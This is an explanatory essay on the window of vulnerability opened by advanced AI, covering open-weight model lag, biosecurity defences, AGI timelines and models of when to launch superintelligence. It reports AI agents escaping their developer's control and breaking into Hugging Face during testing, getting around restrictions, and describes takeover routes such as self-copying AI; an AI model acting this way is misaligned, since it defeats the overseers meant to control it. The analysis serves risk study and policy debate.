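Toner doesn't claim that this will always work. The buffer could be too short, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She writes that she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

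### How long the buffer lasts

The best available measure of this buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Its maker can't recall it or monitor how people use it, and users can often remove the safeguards. The buffer for a dangerous capability therefore ends once an open-weight model has it.

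Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, they found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

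For cyber attacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight models and the leading closed models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the cyber ranges it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

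The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models at developing attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with such work.

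If the four-to-seven-month lag holds for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open model of similar strength would follow between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat such a large jump.

Open models also make attacks cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on the tasks that both solved every time. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

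Four months is a short buffer even for software. At the pace Verizon measured, between a fifth and a half of known flaws would still be unpatched at the end of it, and the time for each flaw is counted only from when someone has found it and written a patch. Developers can add some time by testing a model and warning defenders before releasing it, but only if they keep control of it until then, which OpenAI failed to do with its agents in July 2026.

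### Slower defences in biology

The tools of biology have become much cheaper. Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so the price halved roughly every 14 months. The price of made-to-order DNA, which matters more to anyone trying to engineer an organism, halved roughly every three years, from about $10 a letter around 2000 to less than ten cents two decades later. Skilled laboratory work has not become cheaper at anything like either rate.

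Most defences against pathogens take far longer to put in place than a software patch.

| Defence | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Patching half of the flaws that attackers are using | about two months |
| Covid-19 vaccine, from genome to first authorisation | nearly 11 months |
| Covid-19 vaccination of half of humanity | about two years |
| An American standard for reducing infection through indoor air | over three years from the start of the pandemic |
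| Laws requiring companies to screen DNA orders | 17 years after leading companies began, most countries still have none |

The Covid-19 vaccines were by far the fastest ever made. Scientists designed one of them within days of seeing the virus's genome, and spent nearly all the remaining time on testing and manufacturing. Governments and drug companies have since set a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But work on a vaccine for a particular virus can't begin until someone has seen the virus, so an adaptation buffer that ends before the attack helps little with that work. The buffer is useful for building factories and for developing vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses.

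People can set up DNA-order screening and clean indoor air without knowing which pathogen is coming. Companies that screen orders check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous organism. Screening protects poorly while it is voluntary, since a customer whom one company turns away can try another. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would work against almost anything that spreads through the air, natural or engineered. The obstacle is the number of buildings, most of which will keep their present ventilation for decades unless somebody pays to replace it.

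Only the first defence in the table fits within a four-to-seven-month buffer. But the comparison is rough, because Epoch measured general ability and AISI measured cyber attacks. Nobody has published an equally careful estimate for biology, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that no model can supply by itself.

Developers can try to lengthen the buffer by removing dangerous material from a model's training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that someone might be able to undo it by training the model further.

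### The novice trial

How soon the danger arrives depends partly on whether AI can turn novices into competent laboratory workers, which would increase the number of able people in Sotos's model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that AI models beat its expert baseline by up to 60 per cent on open-ended written questions in chemistry and biology. The British government's announcement of the report, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, added that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that "would previously have been out of reach".

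The only large randomised trial produced much less dramatic results. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

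These percentages represent four of 77 people and five of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95 per cent range for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain that too. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of their estimate included no effect.

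Modest help with each task can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long job. Suppose a job has four steps and a novice has an even chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all four is then 6 per cent. Raising the chance at each step to two-thirds raises the overall chance to 20 per cent. A model could therefore be useful to novices even if few of them finish the job, and a slightly better model could greatly increase the number who do.

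The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make this work easy for novices. It doesn't show how much the models of 2026 would help them, because those models are several generations newer and nobody has published a similar trial of them. Improvement on written questions or in programming is a poor guide to how much a model helps with the practical skills the trial tested, such as keeping cells alive. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training, who might be more dangerous to begin with.

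Toner wrote in 2025 that the adaptation buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If the trial's results are correct, that judgement was premature, but the mistake does little harm if people use the extra time.

### When investment favours defence

AI will probably increase the effort that goes into both attack and defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In a land war between small armies, for example, the defender can't guard the whole border, so the attacker can get through somewhere. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually guard all of it, while the attacker can fit only so many soldiers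 into any one place.

A simplified version of their argument for software shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find each one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
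| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

When neither side looks very hard for flaws, the attacker rarely finds any. As both sides improve, the attacker finds more flaws, most of which the defender has missed. Once both find nearly all of them, little is left to exploit. If AI keeps getting better at finding flaws, software may go through a dangerous period and come out safer than it is now.

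Whether computers end up safer depends on people installing the fixes. If a computer has only 92 per cent of them, the attacker's chance in the 99 per cent row rises from 9.5 to 60 per cent, and it would still be 57 per cent if both sides found every flaw. Programs with more flaws are also harder to defend. For a program with a thousand flaws, each side would have to find all but about one in 100,000 before the attacker's chance fell to 1 per cent. Programmers also keep writing new flaws, although AI could catch many before the product goes on sale.

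Biology may never come to favour the defender. Finding a weakness in a program usually shows how to fix it, and the maker can send the fix to a million computers at almost no cost. Finding a weakness in the human immune system doesn't provide a cure, and nobody can redesign the body the way a company redesigns a program. A pathogen copies itself, but a vaccine has to reach people one at a time, and some will refuse it.

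There are also reasons for hope in biology. An attacker can try a program's defences thousands of times on a private copy, but has no comparable way to test a new pathogen. An engineered disease could also kill the attacker's own family, which should deter most states and many terrorists. And if clean air keeps an outbreak from growing, nobody has to find each possible pathogen first. Investing in such general protections could favour defence, even though research on individual pathogens might favour attack for a long time.

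### Mirror life

When a defence may never be adequate, people can try to prevent the dangerous technology from being developed. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued for this approach to mirror life in the journal *Science*. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each kind. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely with the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might not detect it, because they recognise germs partly by molecular shape, and that the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

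Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. The scientists thought that doing so was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody try to create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. They saw no need to restrict research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

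In Toner's terms, forecasting the danger early gave a buffer of ten years or more. Stopping the work also meant giving up little. Few laboratories were working towards mirror life, no company was selling it, and it offered no obvious military advantage, since it would also threaten the country that released it. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror cells, but abandoned that goal.

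Some biologists consider limits on such a distant technology premature, and nobody can test the worst case safely. A public warning also shows would-be attackers what to aim for, which is the problem Szilard faced in "easy nukes". The scientists had an easier choice than he did, because a malicious group would still need years of frontier research. But each advance in making artificial cells, most of it for good medical reasons, will reduce the work that remains. As more laboratories become able to do that work, they will all have to keep to a voluntary agreement that now involves only a few.

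## Advanced AI

Several of the world's richest companies are competing to build advanced AI, whereas hardly anyone was trying to make mirror life when scientists warned against it. The companies are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can, and then for superintelligence, which would do that work far better. Such AI could open a window of vulnerability, open others sooner by speeding up research, or help close them by supplying defences.

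Advanced AI could open a window of vulnerability if people lost control of it or if somebody used it to seize power. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, describes several routes to catastrophe. An AI that acted independently and outperformed people at most tasks might copy itself across the internet and build an economy that outcompetes the human one. An AI with no aims of its own might tell a reckless person how to make a nuclear weapon from easily available parts. A government might also put an AI in charge of its surveillance, economic planning and military forces, then gradually lose control of the combined system. Such an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent or escaping, because its makers would already have given it weapons and data.

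An AI that speeds up research would bring forward both engineered pathogens and the vaccines against them. Superintelligence might eventually protect humanity from nearly every other threat, by designing defences or helping to enforce agreements. But building it is itself very dangerous, and much of the debate about AI is therefore about when to do so.

### The acute risk period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses the phrase "acute risk period" for the time during which someone could cause an existential catastrophe by building badly controlled AGI. In a strategy update, MIRI (2017) argued that for the future to go well, people would need a long, stable period in which to decide what they want it to be. They could not have that stability while any careless developer might cause such a catastrophe, so the acute risk period would have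 to end first.

MIRI expected that ending the period of high risk would take a new "risk-mitigating technology", and that the most likely way to get this technology in time was to have AGI develop it. The AGI would carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, and its developers would give it only the abilities those tasks required, because every extra ability would make it harder to control. The developers would need a big enough lead over their rivals to spend a long time on safety, tight security, and a good enough understanding of the system to explain what each part did. MIRI did not think any existing project met all these conditions.

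MIRI's plan did not name the technology that would end the danger for everyone. That technology would have to stop all other groups from building dangerous AGI or make their failures survivable. A project that could stop all other groups would hold enormous power, so the plan would reduce the danger of losing control of AI while increasing the danger that someone uses it to dominate everyone else. MIRI wanted the project to be committed to the common good, but outsiders would find that hard to check.

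In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI (2024). In 2023, MIRI began trying to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. A halt would suspend the acute risk period for as long as governments enforced it. The knowledge of how to build such AI would remain, as it did in "easy nukes", and if the computing power needed for a dangerous system kept falling, as Toner expects, enforcement would become harder every year.

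### When it might begin

Forecasts now place the arrival of AGI much sooner than they did in 2022. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reported that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2041. By July 2026, their forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032.

One way to forecast AGI is to extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, used a doubling time of seven months, which suggested that AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within three to six years. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, AI would go from completing day-long tasks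 to completing month-long tasks in about a year and a half.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. However, the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

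Part of the gap comes from the definition of AGI. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could help someone make a pathogen, or escape its developers' control, without being able to outperform a top lawyer. The acute risk period could therefore begin years before AGI in this sense, so 2050 is a poor guide to when precautions will be needed.

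Turchin thinks people should plan for the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI, which he takes to be the date by which it has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of arriving. He compares this to judging a bridge by how soon it could collapse, rather than by when it would collapse on average. If safety researchers aim to be ready by the median date, there is an even chance that AI will arrive before they are ready. In 2021, he thought the 10 per cent date was before 2030. His evidence included trends in computing power and a survey in which experts' estimates of the chance of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year.

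How early to prepare depends on how much worse it is to be ready too late than too early. If each year of being late is 19 times as bad as each year of being early, the best date to be ready is when the chance that AI has already arrived reaches 5 per cent, which is Turchin's figure. If being late and being early were equally bad, the best date would be the median estimate of when AI will arrive.

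An existential catastrophe would be so bad that preparing too late is surely worse than preparing too early, but the bridge comparison leaves out the harm that haste can do. Turchin says that a rushed attempt to ban AI would probably fail and damage slower work on safety. In the survey he used, the 5 per cent date was 2022, so a government that followed his rule would have had to finish its preparations before it knew what dangerous AI would look like.

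### How long to wait

Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a one-off risk *A* of existential catastrophe, that everything else carries a yearly risk *r*, and that a successful launch ends both. Safety research lowers *A* over time. If people launch after *t* years, the chance of a good outcome is

e^(−*rt*) × (1 − *A*(*t*))

Waiting another year makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to the other dangers for longer. It improves humanity's chance of survival only if *A*, the chance that the launch fails, falls by more than *r*(1 − *A*) during that year, where *r* is the annual risk from the other dangers. The factor 1 − *A* appears because an earlier catastrophe makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. If *A* is 10 per cent and *r* is 0.1 per cent, the break-even fall is 0.09 percentage points, so even very slow progress on safety would justify the wait.

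*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) is the source of this rule. In one of its examples, the yearly risk from other dangers, *r*, is 0.1 per cent, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year. Humanity should then wait to launch AGI until the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, this takes 22 years and reduces the total risk from 10 to about 3 per cent. But if the yearly risk from other dangers never falls below some minimum above zero, humanity should eventually launch AGI however dangerous it still is, because waiting for ever would mean certain extinction.

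Individual governments may launch advanced AI too early. If a government fears a nuclear attack and puts the yearly risk to itself at 1 per cent, then under the same formula it would launch advanced AI once the AI risk fell to about 9 per cent. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm. If the technique cut the AI risk from 12 to 8 per cent, this government would launch at once, although it would be better for humanity to wait.

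McAleese used Ord's estimates of other existential risks to work out the case for delaying superintelligence. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and other state risks total only about 0.003 per cent a year, or 3 per cent over a thousand years. If these were the only other dangers, a very long delay would be reasonable.

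Engineered pandemics and other future technologies add a further existential risk of about 8 per cent this century. McAleese's figures favour delaying superintelligence, despite the best argument for haste, which is that it might protect humanity against these technologies if it came first. Launching it in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent risk. Waiting until the AI risk fell to 10 per cent, and facing the 8 per cent in the meantime, would carry a total risk of about 17 per cent. The first year of delay would be worthwhile even if his guess about the pace of safety research were twenty times too high. McAleese nevertheless advises against waiting for centuries, because he expects the research to bring diminishing returns while new dangers keep arriving.

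A delay can also increase *A*. If chips keep improving while nobody builds superintelligence, many more groups will be able to afford to build it when the delay ends, and small groups may have no safety staff.

### Counting the lives of people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours much less delay because he considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, who might die in surgery but is also in danger without it.

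In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

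Bostrom then allows for waiting. The cost of a year's delay is now the 2.5 per cent of people who die during it, 25 times the yearly risk of extinction in Binder's example. If safety research reduces the AI risk at a rate *s*, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

- *r* / (*r* + *s*), to give humanity the best chance of survival (Binder)
- (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*), to give existing people the longest lives (Bostrom)

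Here *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The table applies both formulas to an AI risk that starts at 50 per cent, with *r* at 0.1 per cent.

| Share of remaining AI risk removed each year | Launch at (Bostrom) | Wait | Launch at (Binder) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 9% | 170 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 0.9% | 38 years |
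| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years | 0.14% | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.04% | 3 years |

When safety research is very slow, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch advanced AI immediately despite a 50% chance of extinction, because most people alive today would die before the odds improved much. Under Binder's formula, the best choice is to wait 170 years. Both formulas rest on the same assumptions about how AI works and how fast safety improves, but Binder's also counts the people who would live after us.

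Bostrom's result also depends on superintelligence giving people very long lives. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year but success adds only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk falls from 19 to 6 per cent and the wait doubles to about 20 years.

In a more detailed model by Bostrom, the best time to pause is after AGI has been built but before it is fully deployed. Until AGI exists, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it does, they can study it directly and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress on safety for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would base the length of the pause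 on safety tests, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

The plan is risky because the whole delay comes after a dangerous system exists. Someone could steal the system, rivals could copy it, or it could escape during the tests, as OpenAI's much weaker agents did. Bostrom acknowledges that the world may become more dangerous as AGI approaches, but he treats this as a reason to keep the pause short.

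He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters. Research may move to secret military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban may become permanent. He thinks the leading company would avoid most of these problems if it used up its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that lead at only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model.

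The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This description is only partly fair, because Bostrom wants a pause at the end and says that his models do not imply any particular policy. But his calculation leaves out most of what people mean by an existential catastrophe. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom wrote that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but had left that for future work "which might never get done". In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's long-term survival more likely.

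Maximising average life expectancy can favour policies that few people would call good, even if only people alive now count. A launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, which makes immediate launch attractive in fewer cases. He also accepts that a dying person has much less to lose from a risky launch than a healthy child. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, but the child would face the same risk of extinction without having agreed to it.

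### "An extra year or two"

Häggström makes the same complaint about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei thinks humanity is entering the same stage, and that AI as capable as a country full of geniuses might be only a year or two away. He fears that it could escape control, help individuals make biological weapons, or help governments seize power. But he considers it unrealistic to stop developing AI, because other companies and authoritarian states would continue. He wants to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies have time to build AI more carefully.

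By September 2026, Amodei was calling for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its rivals.

Under Binder's rule, such a delay is easy to justify. If the AI risk is 10 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay reduces it by 1.9 percentage points. The other dangers add only about 0.2 points of risk in that time.

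The calculation assumes that every company waits. If the most careful company stops and a less careful one launches first, *A* rises instead. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and a slowdown by all competitors would help preserve its position. That is a good reason to have outsiders check any agreement, but it doesn't make the delay less valuable.

### A century in a decade

An extra year would matter more if AI had begun to speed up everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025 the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could do about ten times as much work as the year before. Together these trends would allow the number of AI researchers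 to grow 25-fold a year, so AI's research effort would greatly exceed that of all human scientists soon after matching it.

Discoveries grow more slowly than research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Even in their conservative projection, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. They find that this is more than enough, even after allowing for a further factor of ten in case experiments and equipment slow research.

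That allowance is the weakest part of the argument. If a field needs ten years of observations, more thinking won't produce them in one. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a century's worth of overall progress doesn't require every field to speed up, and that AI could plan experiments much better or replace some with simulations. They expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and much less in drug development. For the window of vulnerability, this unevenness may be as dangerous as the speed, because AI could shorten the design of a pathogen to days while a vaccine against it still needed months of trials.

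"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold acceleration in technological progress by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this compressed history, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. People would not think or negotiate any faster, so it would be as though everyone had lived through the actual century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

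Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that faster progress can lower the cumulative risk, assuming that protection keeps pace. If access to dangerous technology spread ten times faster, the number of dangerous actors in Shovelain and Turchin's model would double every two and a half months, and the cumulative risk would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about eleven months instead of nine years. Legislation and international negotiations would still take years.

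MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that well-controlled superintelligence could solve many of these problems, but they argue against leaving all of them to it because some dangers will arrive first. They add that some solutions also have to come before superintelligence, such as agreements to share power, which are easier to reach while nobody knows who would have to give it up.

### AI as normal technology

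Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the world will change nearly that fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to change how they work. Better AI can speed up invention without much effect on the other two. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers around it.

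AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. An American company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and independent researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever AI could do serious harm. Companies would then give AI more responsibility only as it proved reliable, and society would have time to learn from many small failures.

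They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable AI can do little damage if people restrict its access, monitor it, and can shut it off, as engineers already do with other unreliable systems. They think it is a mistake to rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful depends on context. An AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether its user is a salesman or a fraudster, so they think improving email filters is the better defence.

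Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning many overlapping defences that limit the harm when something goes wrong. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. If they are right, there may be no acute risk period, or it may come gradually enough for ordinary regulation to deal with it. A long delay would then sacrifice a great deal to prevent very little harm.

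The record of earlier technologies supports the claim that adoption is slow, and so does the time organisations take to install software patches. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. Criminals can use AI without a regulator's approval, and organisations that are slow to patch their software are easier targets. A company can also use AI to build better AI before hospitals and factories adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them.

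Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on control is good, but OpenAI's agents got around the company's restrictions more than once in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such failures lead to better safeguards, as they have in aviation. That argument works for AI as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from.

### When obedient AI is still dangerous

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, agrees that making AI models behave well is not enough, but he is much more pessimistic. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (December 2024), he guessed that superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away. He worries mainly that it would help people discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple set of instructions for causing a catastrophe cheaply. Nobody knows of one today, but people in 1900 did not suspect that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city.

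Like von Neumann, Nielsen doubts that people can separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that understood nature far better than people do would find many more useful truths, and dangerous ones closely tied to them. According to Nielsen, it doesn't matter much whether such a system obeys its user or acts for itself. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage if a cult like Aum Shinrikyo controlled it.

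In a later essay, Nielsen argues that the usual safeguard, training AI to refuse dangerous requests, will not last. Although developers can agree on what it means to understand nature, they will never all agree on which truths to withhold. Armed forces and some open-source groups will want models without the restrictions. Restrictions are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a freely available model to give much more help with making pandemic pathogens cost only a few hundred dollars.

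Nielsen also argues that research on alignment, which aims to make AI do what people want, may increase existential risk. Customers don't want to buy an AI that lies or ignores instructions, so alignment research makes AI more profitable and speeds up its development. Companies will pay for the safety their customers notice, but no customer pays them to prevent other people from discovering a recipe for ruin. He would put more effort into protections that the market neglects, and into developing defensive technologies before dangerous ones.

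Nielsen takes seriously the reply that institutions will adapt, as they have to thousands of earlier inventions. He expects this to work well at first, so people who warn about catastrophe will keep seeming wrong. It would stop working if discoveries came too fast or if there were no practical defence against some recipe. He admits that nobody can yet show that such recipes exist. He compares the subject to climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists using simple models reached opposite conclusions.

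One reader objected in a comment on the essay, suggesting that AI could be aligned to a broader principle, such as refusing to develop any technology that human institutions couldn't handle. People foresaw the dangers of the nuclear chain reaction and of mirror life early, so a superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers too. This would help if every powerful system followed the principle, but Nielsen argues that some developers will leave it out. Another reader objected that only an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting safety, and that all other defences only delay a catastrophe.

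Nielsen is also less convincing about alignment research. If companies would build superintelligence almost as quickly without it, abandoning the research would leave the recipes for ruin in place and make losing control of AI more likely. One commenter pointed out that an AI that escaped control might not need a new weapon, since it could take over the robots and infrastructure that people had come to depend on. Nielsen does not deny that AI could escape control, so his argument better supports funding other protections alongside alignment research than abandoning that research.

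His argument also changes the calculation about delay. Binder's rule assumes that a successful launch ends the danger. Suppose instead that, after a successful launch, humanity has only a chance *V* of surviving what AI helps people to invent. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if

(fall in *A*) / (1 − *A*) + (rise in *V*) / *V* > *r*

If waiting does not improve *V*, the second term is zero and the rule is the same as before. But if people used the year to screen DNA orders and clean the air in public buildings, and this raised *V* from 80 to 81 per cent, that alone would increase humanity's overall chance by a relative 1.25 per cent, even if nobody had made the AI itself any safer. This gain is more than ten times the loss from waiting a year if *r* were 0.1 per cent.

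## Whether the window can close, and why its length matters

Getting through a dangerous century is worth far more if a long, safe period follows than if the next century is just as dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this point against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it matters vastly more than fighting poverty or disease. He argues that the first belief undermines the second unless the danger will soon fall to almost nothing.

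### The value of one safer century

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value, *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

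The whole future is worth only four times as much as a single century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose this century's risk falls by a fraction *f* and all later risks stay the same. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

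The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk, *r*, is. When *r* is high there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent.

By ordinary standards this is still a lot. Cutting the risk by 1 per cent of its level would be worth a hundredth of a century, or one more year of everything good in the world. But the simple model does not support the view, held by some writers, that even a minute reduction in existential risk outweighs almost anything else. Cutting the risk by one part in a trillion would be worth about ten months of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

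Counting in percentage points makes the model even less favourable to pessimists, as Thorstad calls those who put the risk at around 20 per cent per century. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century, while lowering it from 2 to 1 per cent is worth half a century. Making the reduction permanent doesn't help the pessimists much either. Cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent in every century, would be worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2 per cent, would be worth 45 centuries.

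### Adding a window

A pessimist can escape this result by claiming that the danger is temporary. Suppose the window lasts *N* centuries, each with risk *r*, and that every later century has a much lower risk, *q*. Someone again cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, which raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*. If humanity does survive, it can expect two things:

- the centuries of the window, including this one, worth *v*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*)/*r*
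- a chance of (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) of reaching the safe period, worth *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

Multiplying both by *fr* gives

gain = *fv*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*) + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

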